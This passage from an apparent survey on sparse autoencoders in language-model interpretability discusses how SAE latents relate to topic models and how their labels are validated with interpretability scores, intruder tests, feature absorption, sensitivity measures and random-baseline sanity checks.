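Topic k receives about ρθₖ contributions. Because they are many and weak, their total strength follows a gamma distribution with shape κθₖ and a rate β that all topics share. Because they all point the same way, they add up to a single multiple of μₖ. And because the topics' strengths are independent, their sum s also follows a gamma distribution, with shape κ, and doesn't depend on how the topics share it. If κ is large, the topics' shares of s will be close to the topic proportions, which gives

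D = s × (θ₁μ₁ + θ₂μ₂ + …) + noise

Let aₖ = sθₖ, and let the directions μₖ be the columns of a matrix W. The equation becomes D = Wa + noise. Apart from the offset, Wa is the output of a sparse autoencoder's decoder, with a as the activation values. The toy example from the first section had activation values of 1 and 2, so the total strength s would be 3, and the topic proportions would be one third and two thirds.

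The last step is to find the most probable activation values for a given embedding. These maximise the probability of D given a, multiplied by the probability of a before seeing D. Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a sum to be minimised. The normally distributed noise contributes ‖D − Wa‖² ÷ 2σ². Girrbach and Akata then set κ to 1 and treat all mixes of topics as equally probable beforehand. The probability of s is now proportional to e^(−βs), which contributes βs. Since the topic proportions add up to one, s is simply the sum of the activation values, ‖a‖₁. The sum to minimise is therefore

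‖D − Wa‖² ÷ 2σ² + β‖a‖₁

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the usual loss, which is a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty with weight λ = 2σ²β. For TopK autoencoders, Girrbach and Akata replace the first assumption with a fixed limit on the number of active topics. Finding the best set of topics would then require trying every combination, so the encoder only approximates the most probable answer.

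Setting κ to 1 is awkward because an earlier step needed κ to be large. This probably doesn't matter much, since looking for the most probable a directly, instead of the most probable s and θ, gives the same loss when κ equals the number of topics, which is usually in the thousands.

### What the derivation leaves open

Girrbach and Akata conclude that latents are thematic components that together explain an embedding, rather than controls that each have one meaning and can steer a model. They think sparse autoencoders may be better suited to finding and organising themes in data than to controlling a model through single latents.

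The derivation shows that someone who believed the continuous topic model would have a reason to minimise this loss. It doesn't show that embeddings come about this way, just as fitting a line by least squares doesn't make the errors normally distributed. The same loss also follows from assuming only that an embedding is a sum of fixed directions with independent, exponentially distributed strengths, and these directions could stand for themes, writing styles or anything else.

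The claim that latents aren't controls doesn't follow from the derivation, because neither the account nor the loss includes the language model's output. Experiments are needed to find out whether latents can steer a model. Arad and colleagues found that steering worked two to three times better once they dropped latents with little effect on the output.

The derivation also doesn't involve labels, so it can't show that a latent measures the concept in its label. Girrbach and Akata made topics by estimating word probabilities for each latent and merging similar latents. To test the topics' coherence, they had a language model look for an intruder among six words. With 50 topics, it found the intruder 54% of the time on average across five text collections, compared with 45% for topics from the next best method and 17% for guessing. They also had a language model judge whether topics were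 relevant to the documents in which they were active, which is closer to a test of validity, but a coarse one.

Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that activation values don't always match how important a topic is to a document, and that embeddings also encode sentiment, length and style. They advise validating the results qualitatively before drawing conclusions about sensitive or sociological data.

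One of their own examples shows why this is good advice. They had a model write captions for 177,897 Japanese woodblock prints, computed embeddings of the captions and compared topics across periods. They report that domestic scenes were most common between 1780 and 1804 and then declined, and that traditional clothing appears much less often in twentieth-century prints. These are measurements of historical change, but if the captions tended to mention clothing when a print looked old and composition when it looked modern, the clothing topic would decline even if the clothes in the prints stayed the same. Comparing the topic with hand-coded prints from each period would test for this.

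### Where the comparison with social science breaks down

The methods for validating topics apply almost unchanged to claims that a latent measures something in texts. Claims about the model itself are easier to test than claims about a society in some ways and harder in others.

Causal claims about sparse autoencoder latents are easier to test than causal claims about topics because a researcher can copy a network, rerun it and alter it. For example, a researcher can run a language model twice on the same prompt, change one latent's activation value in the second run, and compare the outputs. Political scientists can't rerun the Senate of 2007 with one senator slightly less interested in health care. Borsboom and colleagues required that variations in an attribute cause variations in the measure. Political scientists can usually support such a claim only indirectly, but researchers studying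 a network can test many of them by experiment.

Hu and colleagues warn that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover their song. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions that receive signals from it. In language models, when researchers remove attention heads, which move information between tokens, later components sometimes compensate for part of the loss. So a small effect doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the component, and a large effect may come partly from disturbing other components.

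Claims about a model are harder to test because nobody has a list of its variables. A political scientist can decide that health care includes veterans' hospitals and have people code posts by that definition. A researcher can define "Arabic text" just as carefully, but the definition may not match any variable in the language model. The model might have one variable for the script, another for formal Arabic and none for the language as a whole. Hand-coded passages would show that the latent is an imperfect measure of Arabic, but not which variables the model has instead.

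Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't produce the missing list. Hu and colleagues note that the latents are only one way to decompose a model's activity, and that individual latents may differ between autoencoders trained separately on the same model. They recommend treating the choice of unit (neuron, latent or larger group) as a hypothesis to test. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders with some parts frozen instead of trained had latents nearly as interpretable as those of fully trained ones.

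*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives an example of what can happen without an agreed list. Two groups of researchers studied how a model performs the same algorithmic task and produced explanations that each appeared valid but contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a valid explanation of this kind to refer to real entities inside the model, trace a chain of causes and make testable predictions, and a plausible label does none of these by itself.

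Errors are also harder to interpret for latents than for topics. If a topic labelled "health care" has a high proportion in a post about farming, this counts against the measure. If a latent labelled "Arabic text" is active on a Persian passage, the label may be wrong, or the model may have mistaken Persian for Arabic. In the second case, the latent accurately measures a model that made a mistake. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) describes three criteria that Harding proposed for when a model represents a property. Its activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to making misrepresentation a criterion. Even so, anyone validating a latent needs a way to distinguish the model's mistakes from errors in the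 label. Here, they could check whether the model then treats the passage as Arabic, perhaps by replying in Arabic or mistranslating words that the two languages share.

Choosing the texts is also difficult. A political scientist usually studies a definite collection, such as every post by a senator in one year, and can draw a random sample from it. A language model can receive any text, so if a latent matches its label on nearly all of Wikipedia but fails on computer code, no natural collection determines how much each result should count.

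### Discovering concepts instead of measuring them

Peng and colleagues use their distinction between discovering concepts and acting on known ones to defend sparse autoencoders. Most of the disappointing results come from tasks with known concepts. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used latents did no better than those that used the language model's activations directly. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the autoencoder loses some information when it rebuilds the activations. In steering, asking the model to mention a concept worked better than raising a latent's activation value.

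However, a classifier or prompt is little help to someone who doesn't yet know which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder provides a list of candidate concepts short enough to search. Peng and colleagues add that once a researcher has found and named a promising concept, people or a language model can mark it in the texts directly. The researcher then no longer needs the activation values, so it matters much less if the latent was unreliable.

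The best-developed example is a method called HypotheSAEs, which Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use to find concepts that predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines gets more clicks. It works like this:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of the texts.
2. Use a regression that sets most coefficients to zero to select the latents that best predict the outcome, for example 20 of them.
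3. Have a language model write several candidate labels for each selected latent, and keep the one that best distinguishes texts with high activation values from texts with low ones.
4. Have a language model mark which texts in a held-out set fit each label, and test whether these marks predict the outcome.

The third step can lose some of what the second step found, and Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much. Let the separation S of a latent be the difference in the average outcome between texts on which it is active and all other texts, ignoring the sign. Define S for a label in the same way, using texts that do or don't fit it. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

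|S(label) − S(latent)| ≤ (1 − the lower of precision and recall) ÷ (the lower of the share of texts that don't fit the label and the share on which the latent is inactive)

Precision and recall here describe how well the label and the latent agree. Suppose the latent's separation is 0.30, the lower of precision and recall is 0.8, and the lower share in the denominator is 0.95. The label's separation can differ from the latent's by at most 0.2 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.21, so it must be at least 0.09. If precision or recall falls to 0.6, the maximum difference rises to 0.42, which is more than 0.30, so the label might not predict the outcome at all.

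Movva and colleagues used HypotheSAEs to generate 20 hypotheses for each of three collections of texts, which were pairs of news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress. On held-out texts, 45 of the 60 hypotheses were statistically significant after a correction for testing 20 at once, compared with 24 for the best of three other methods. For headlines, HypotheSAEs produced 15 significant hypotheses and the topic model BERTopic produced one. Headlines that mentioned surprise tended to get more clicks, and headlines with a question for the reader tended to get fewer. BERTopic may have done badly because it assigns each headline to one group, usually by subject, while a headline on almost any subject can mention surprise.

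The hypotheses can also be easier to interpret than lists of words. An earlier study of Congress found that Democrats say "oil companies" more often, which doesn't show what Democrats think of those companies. The corresponding hypothesis from HypotheSAEs is that Democrats criticise oil companies or their practices.

In a test with known answers, Movva and colleagues tried to recover five categories of Wikipedia articles. Two hypotheses matched exactly, and the other three were related but slightly too narrow or too broad. One described highways in New York State, but the category covered roads throughout the Northeast. A researcher could easily miss such a mistake without a known answer to compare with.

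The held-out test protects against chance findings, as the split samples of Egami and colleagues do. It tests the label instead of the latent, so if the label describes the latent badly but still predicts clicks, the hypothesis about headlines stands. The researcher still has to check that the language model marking the headlines applies "surprise" as intended, which requires a definition and some hand-coded headlines.

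A significant hypothesis can also have an uninteresting explanation. For example, Democrats might criticise oil companies more often only because they speak more often in energy debates. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method to let researchers account for such differences when they select latents.

Researchers can discard the activation values only when their claim is about texts. When the claim is about the language model, the activation values are part of what they want to explain. Annotating the couplet, for example, would not reveal whether the model had selected "rabbit" before it began the second line. Peng and colleagues rightly say that it is easy to check whether a latent for addition is active while a model adds, but a latent could be active during every addition without contributing to the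 answer.

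## Whether a readable latent fires when its label says it should

A claim about texts is the easiest of the three kinds of claim about a latent to check, because people can read the texts. But researchers usually check labels with an automated interpretability score, and the common versions of this score are much better at measuring whether the passages that activate a latent fit its label than at detecting passages that fit the label but don't activate the latent.

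### Automated interpretability scoring

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline that uses language models to write and score labels. Several later studies use it or adapt it. *Group-SAE* (2024), for example, scored 64 random latents from each autoencoder in roughly this way:

1. Run the language model under study on ten million tokens of text and record where each latent is active.
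2. Show a second language model, the explainer, ten passages that activate the latent and ten random ones, each 32 tokens long. The explainer writes a label.
3. Give the label and a set of passages to a scorer, also a language model, without the activation values.
4. Compare the scorer's answers with the latent's actual activations.

In detection, the scorer decides whether a passage activates the latent anywhere. In fuzzing, it sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the latent. In simulation, an older task, it predicts an activation value for every token, which takes much more compute.

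A low score can come from a label that is too narrow. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that when the scorer predicted an activation, it was right 85% of the time on average, but it found only 64% of the activating examples. The explainer had written the labels from the examples with the highest activation values, so the labels often didn't fit examples with weaker activations. This is easy to fix by showing the explainer examples from the whole range of activation values and having it write a new label.

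### How a latent can miss most of a concept and still score well

Suppose a latent has the label "legal terms". In a collection of a million tokens, it fires on 100, of which 90 are legal terms. The collection contains 900 legal terms altogether. As a measure of legal terms, the latent has a precision of 90 ÷ 100 = 90% and a recall of 90 ÷ 900 = 10%. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score:

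F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1.0 = 0.18

Suppose a scorer that identifies legal terms perfectly is given 50 tokens on which the latent fires and 50 random tokens on which it doesn't. About 45 of the first 50 are legal terms, so the scorer gets those right. The other 50 come from 999,900 tokens, of which only 810 are legal terms. The chance that the sample includes any of the 810 is about 4%, so the scorer will usually get all 50 right too, and the label will score about 95%.

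A latent that fired on all 900 legal terms and 100 other tokens would also score about 95%, although its recall would be 100% instead of 10%. Real scorers judge passages rather than single tokens, but this helps only a little, because even if every missed legal term were in a different 32-token passage, only about one passage in 39 would contain one. Fuzzing may not help at all, since some versions use only passages that activate the latent.

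This high score comes from a flaw in the test, and a better test would start from the concept. A researcher could have people mark legal terms in a random sample of the collection and count how many of them activate the latent. Political scientists use the same kind of hand-coded sample to check topics, and here it would show a recall of about 10%. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids human coding by constructing artificial activations from 16,384 known features, so researchers can calculate each latent's precision and recall exactly.

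The 810 missing terms have two possible explanations. The latent may fire on nearly all words about contracts and on no other legal terms, in which case the label is too broad and changing it to "contract terms" would fix it. Or the latent may fire on "plaintiff" in one sentence but not in a very similar one, in which case no sensible label will fit and the problem is in the latent itself.

### Reading only the strongest activations

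Researchers were labelling units from their highest activations before they used sparse autoencoders. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in BERT, an early language model. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that activated a given neuron most.

In a dataset of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In a dataset of Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they were about people taking out documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had used only one dataset would have confidently chosen a label that did not fit the other two.

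Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that activated a neuron most or random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 top-activating sets, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. So the patterns were real, but they changed with the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

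Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Sentences with similar meanings have nearby vectors, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore often have nearby vectors and resemble each other, even if the direction has no general meaning. Random directions showed patterns about as often as neurons did.

It is a mistake to assume that a label taken from one dataset holds for all text, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. But relabelling doesn't help if a neuron has no consistent meaning. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to provide units with consistent meanings, but the same mistake is possible with them. Schmidt could similarly have labelled a topic "transatlantic shipping" based on its top ten places, even though it also included Pacific whalers.

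### Intruder tests for latents

An automated interpretability score depends on the explainer, the scorer and the latent, so a low score doesn't show which of them failed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, therefore removed the label altogether. They adapted the word intrusion task that Chang and colleagues designed for topics:

1. Divide the latent's activation values into ten equal groups, from weakest to strongest, and pick one group at random.
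2. Draw four passages from that group, with the activating tokens highlighted.
3. Add an intruder, a passage that activates other latents but not this one, with about as many random tokens highlighted.
4. Show the five passages in random order to a person or a language model, who picks the intruder. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose did the intruder task themselves for 56 latents from autoencoders trained on a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% for the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%.

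Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from 2024, did the same task, and its scores for the 56 latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. On a smaller set of 40 latents, the two human judges' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and the model's correlated at 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's. The model therefore agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other, much closer than NPMI comes for topics. However, the human judges were the researchers who designed the test, and in the smaller set they saw only three to five questions per latent. The choice of language model also matters, because Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, and a researcher who relied on it would have judged most latents unreadable.

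Paulo and Belrose also tried a test that takes much less compute and needs no large language model. It uses a small embedding model to compute a vector for each passage, then checks whether the vectors for activating passages are closer to each other than to the vectors for other passages. The results correlated with the human intruder scores at only 0.48, probably because the vectors mostly reflect a passage's general subject and contain little information about which token activates the latent.

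In another variant, all five passages activated the latent, but the intruder came from a different strength group. When four passages came from the strongest group and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the intruder 51% of the time. This suggests that latents do more than record whether a concept is present, because their strong and weak activations would then look alike. A label that fits the strongest activations may therefore fit the weak ones badly, and a researcher who counts every activation above zero should check both.

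Intruder tests measure coherence for latents, as they do for topics. They can show that the passages that activate a latent have something in common, but not that the latent fires on everything else that shares it. For the "legal terms" latent, people would find the intruder easily, because the four passages would mostly be legal and the intruder almost never would.

### Feature absorption

A latent can systematically miss cases that its label covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, examined latents that track the first letter of a word, a convenient concept because it can be checked without human coding. One latent for the language model Gemma 2 2B seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a second latent that fires on "short" and its variants was active instead.

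The sparsity penalty encourages a latent to stay inactive on some words that fit its label, just as it can encourage an autoencoder to give any common combination of features its own latent. Suppose the vector for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. The autoencoder can reconstruct this vector with two latents that each have an activation of 1, or with a single "short" latent that points halfway between the two directions and has an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The single latent has a lower penalty and no reconstruction error, provided that the "starts with S" latent stays inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the more specific latent has absorbed part of the general one.

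They confirmed this in an artificial setting with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general feature, the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. They then found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

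*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives a small example of how to measure absorption, in which other latents fire on words the main latent misses. Of ten words that start with S, the main latent fires on seven. Another latent fires on "short" and "small", and a third fires on "sound". The main latent's recall is 70%, and its absorption score is 30% because other latents cover all three missed words. If no other latent covered them, recall would still be 70%, but the absorption score would be zero.

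The problem here is with the latent. A researcher could change the label to "starts with S, except 'short'", but the list of exceptions may be long and follows no pattern that a reader could guess. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity didn't solve the problem. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in autoencoders with few active latents, and the reverse in those with many. None did as well as a classifier trained directly on the language model's activations, so the classifier is the better choice for someone who only wants to find words that start with S. Someone who has to use latents can look for others that cover the missing cases and count them together with the first.

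Splitting a concept between latents is sometimes harmless. In one autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". Both labels are accurate, and adding the two latents together measures whether a word starts with the letter in either case.

### Feature sensitivity

A word's first letter is easy to check, but most labels have no list of correct answers to check against. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, instead collect 15 short texts that activate a latent and have a language model write ten more like them, without showing it a label. They define the latent's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activate it.

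They applied this to an autoencoder with about a million latents, also for Gemma 2 2B. Most of the latents they tested did well, but 82 of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The correlation between sensitivity and the interpretability score was only 0.24.

To test whether the new texts were simply bad imitations, Tian and colleagues had people compare texts with a latent's known examples, without telling them where each text came from. The judges rated 79% of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from its examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 "unrelated".

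Since there was no label, the problem must be with the latent, or at least with the assumption that it tracks what people see in its examples. It might respond consistently to a detail of wording that the judges didn't notice. This makes little difference for measurement, because any label people wrote from those examples would also lead readers to expect activations that don't occur.

In early trials, the new texts activated the latent less often when Tian and colleagues added an automatically written label to the instructions, apparently because some labels were too general. If texts written from the examples activate the latent but texts written from the label don't, the label is at fault and needs rewriting.

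Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for autoencoders with 65,000 latents, but 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. These averages exclude many latents, including all that were active fewer than 15 times in two million tokens. In the largest autoencoders, 79% of latents were excluded, so the averages provide little information about rare concepts.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied rarer latents in TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k highest-scoring latents for each input. They measured how often a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. For GPT-2, this rate fell for rare latents from an average of 0.650 in a small autoencoder to 0.585 in a larger one with a higher k, while common latents stayed above 0.95.

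Varying the size and k separately showed that k was responsible. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average for rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497, even though the autoencoder rebuilt the activations more accurately. With a high k, many latents score close to the cutoff, and a small change in wording can push one below it. One rare latent ranked 128th on a text, the last place that counted, and dropped to 155th on a paraphrase. Active latents nearest the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it.

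Huang and colleagues tried to fix this in training by adding a loss term that penalises the autoencoder when a paraphrase pushes an active latent below its competitors. On new texts, the average for rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555. The same change helped only slightly with the language model Qwen2.5 and not at all with Gemma 2.

Huang and colleagues' finding about k seems to conflict with that of Tian and colleagues, who found higher average sensitivity in autoencoders with more active latents. But the two studies tested different latents on different texts. Huang and colleagues also measured activations on the average vector of a whole text, although the autoencoder had mostly learned from single tokens. A paraphrase may also remove the word that a latent tracks. The latent should then stop firing, and the test would be wrong to count this as a failure.

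### Tests against human annotations

The most direct test compares latents with human-annotated concepts. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, ran this test on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, so their numbers may not carry over to language models. They used photographs of birds annotated with 312 attributes, such as "striped breast", and everyday scenes annotated with 80 kinds of object.

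For each concept, they found the latent with the highest F1 score. They also built groups of up to three latents. They picked the latent that best matched the annotations, set aside the images it covered, and repeated this on the remaining images until they had three latents or the match stopped improving. Groups matched the concepts better than single latents did, as expected if autoencoders often divide a concept among several latents. Even the groups did clearly worse than classifiers trained directly on the image models' vectors.

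A latent can match a concept's annotations because it responds to something that merely accompanies the concept. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as an umbrella being removed or a bird's plain breast becoming spotted. A latent that tracks umbrellas should switch off when the umbrella is removed. After checking the pairs, they kept 2,933 of birds and 2,534 of scenes. Larger autoencoders often matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to these edits. For TopK autoencoders trained on CLIP's vectors for birds, the response to edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply, while the match with annotations kept improving over most of the range of sizes.

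The examples show several different faults. The latent that best matched "sports ball" had four top images that were all about tennis, and one of them showed no ball, so the label is wrong and "tennis" would be better. The latents for "orange upperparts" also fired on birds with orange underparts, so their label is too specific. Some birds that activated the latents for "striped breast" had stripes that the annotators had failed to mark, which is a fault in the test. The latents for "giraffe", by contrast, had only giraffes among their top images in every version shown.

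### Diagnosing failures in DECODE

With thousands of latents, a researcher also needs to know which kind of fault is most common. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a program to help experts work this out, and tested it on 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 9B. An expert sees 20 passages that activate a latent, five from each of four levels of strength, along with nine scores and labels from three language models. The expert first compares pairs of similar latents, then judges whether the labels fit and, if they don't, decides what went wrong. Classifiers extend the expert's decisions to the latents nobody inspected.

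Three experts each spent about two hours on the task, with these results:

| Diagnosis | What is at fault | Share of latents | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | Nothing found | 45–51% | Keep the label |
| Noisy activation | The latent: its passages share no pattern | 43–46% | Retrain the autoencoder or discard the latent |
| Missed context | The label: it omits a shared subject or tone | 1–4% | Write a new label |
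| Missed syntax | The label: it omits a shared word part or other surface pattern | 0.4–7% | Write a new label |
| Incoherent splitting | The latents: two of them divide a concept arbitrarily | 0.1–0.3% | Retrain the autoencoder |

All three experts attributed most failures to the latents, so better labels would not fix those failures. The scores did not reveal many of them. When Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with fixed score thresholds, 58% of the noisy latents passed as well explained.

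One expert found a latent that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own latent. Each label looked accurate by itself, and the expert noticed the gap only when reading both latents' passages side by side.

The percentages are rough because each expert gave a final diagnosis for only about a hundred latents. Kim and colleagues compared the results with 233 latents that one of them had diagnosed more slowly with help from a language model. The experts' F1 scores, averaged over the five diagnoses, were between 0.37 and 0.41, hardly better than the 0.36 for fixed thresholds. The experts did catch far more of the noisy latents, and combining all three experts raised the score to 0.62. Most of the errors came from the classifiers that extended the experts' decisions.

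A diagnosis of "well explained" also doesn't show that a latent fires whenever its label applies. The experts read passages on which a latent was active, and the scores used random passages for comparison. A latent that fires on only a tenth of all legal terms could still be diagnosed as well explained, unless the experts happened to compare it with a latent that fires on some of the other terms.

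### Where labels hold up

Some uses of latents work well despite these problems. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used an autoencoder with 65,536 latents to compare collections of documents. They measured the share of documents in each collection that activated each latent and looked for the largest differences. They tested this on film descriptions from different genres and on answers a language model had written in different tones. A language model rated how well the top five labels matched the known difference, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same. The average scores were 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones.

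In another test, ten texts with unusual combinations of traits, such as Croatian with many emojis, were hidden among 990 ordinary ones. These combinations showed up in the latents, but a language model that read the texts directly found them only in some runs, depending on the order of the texts.

As with topics, low recall does little harm to comparisons between collections if it is equally low in both. Unequal recall can even reverse a difference. Suppose 30% of the documents in one collection and 10% in another are about law. If a latent fires on 20% of the legal documents in the first, 80% of those in the second, and no other documents, it will fire on 6% of the first collection and 8% of the second.

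Jiang and colleagues compared language models without knowing in advance how they differed. They relabelled the 200 latents with the largest differences because they expected some bad labels, then had a language model check every response for each proposed difference. By this count, Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than other leading models of the time. If the checking model read the responses correctly, an unreliable latent could not have created this difference, though it could have made the researchers overlook others.

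## Whether a readable latent shows what the model represents or uses

A latent that fires exactly when its label applies is a good measure of the text, but it may still be a poor guide to what the language model represents or uses. To test how much readability depends on learning, several teams have replaced parts of the sparse autoencoder, or the whole language model, with random numbers. If the latents stay readable, readability isn't good evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model learned.

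### Artificial activations with known features

Nobody has a list of a real model's features to compare latents with, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues began with artificial activations built from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and made each activation vector a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on these vectors, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, to match the true features.

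A common measure of how well an autoencoder rebuilds its input is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error ÷ average squared distance of the inputs from their mean)

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an autoencoder that always outputs the mean. To check whether the autoencoders had also found the features, Korznikov and colleagues looked for the latent with the highest cosine similarity to each feature. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

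In the more realistic version of the test, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. In a simpler version, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none, although their explained variance was still about 0.67. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

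An autoencoder can reconstruct vectors well from wrong directions because it has so many to choose from. Twenty directions picked without looking at a 100-dimensional vector capture about 20% of its squared length on average. But the autoencoder can pick a different 20 out of 3,200 for each vector and rebuild most of it without using any true features.

TopK's near-perfect result shows that the simpler task is solvable. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because it allows exactly 20 active latents for every vector, while BatchTopK only has to average 20 over a batch, which leaves more room for alternative solutions. TopK also performed best on a more structured set of artificial activations. These results depend on how the researchers built the data. In their own tests the features occurred independently, unlike features of language, so the percentages don't estimate how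 many features an autoencoder misses in a real model. They do show that explained variance can be fairly high even when nearly all the latents are wrong.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with three deliberately handicapped ones:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent's direction is random and never changes. Training adjusts only the encoder, which decides when the latent is active.
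- In the frozen encoder, the encoder's weights are random and never change. Training adjusts the activation thresholds and the latents' directions.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each latent's direction starts out random and can turn, but its cosine similarity to the starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or more.

They ran three tests besides reconstruction. The first was the usual automated interpretability score. In the probing test, they picked the single latent that best separated texts with a concept from texts without it, then measured how accurately a simple classifier could detect the concept from that latent alone. Guessing gives 0.5. In the causal editing test, they took a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replaced some of the latents' values for "Paris" with the values for "Tokyo". They then checked whether the model placed Paris in Japan while still completing other facts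 about Paris correctly. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

The headline result is that the baselines nearly matched the trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline achieved all three scores. The table shows BatchTopK autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three runs:

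| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder did well on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder did well on causal editing. Across two models and three layers, full training significantly outperformed a baseline in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Training therefore usually helps, though often only a little.

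Some of the close results on causal editing also can't show that random directions are as good as learned ones, because the test hardly separates a working autoencoder from a broken one. An edit that changes nothing fails the first half of the test and passes the second, so it scores about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to no effect. In the language model Llama 3 8B, one frozen autoencoder failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, but still scored 0.485 on causal editing. The fully trained version scored 0.527.

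### How random the baselines are

All of these baselines still learn something, and the soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. Gemma's activation vectors have 2,304 numbers, so two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 1 ÷ √2304 ≈ 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that starting point, which is nearly thirty times the typical chance value.

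Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the probability of any latent reaching a given feature's exact direction is effectively zero, but a latent that points partly towards a feature may be enough to pass these tests. A stricter limit on movement is therefore more informative. When they required each latent to keep a similarity of 0.95 to its starting direction, which allows a similarity of at most about 0.31 to a feature perpendicular to that direction, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The scores apparently don't depend much on how far the directions can move.

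The best version of the frozen decoder also contains some information about the real activations, because the researchers drew its random directions to match the activations' overall spread.

Labels depend more on the encoder than on the directions, because a label describes when a latent is active, and the encoder determines that. The encoder learns freely in both decoder baselines, so their high interpretability scores are not so surprising. The frozen encoder is the stronger test because its weights are random, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. That is still a substantial share for random weights, but they act on the activations of a trained language model, which already organise text by meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues had similarly found readable patterns along random directions in BERT.

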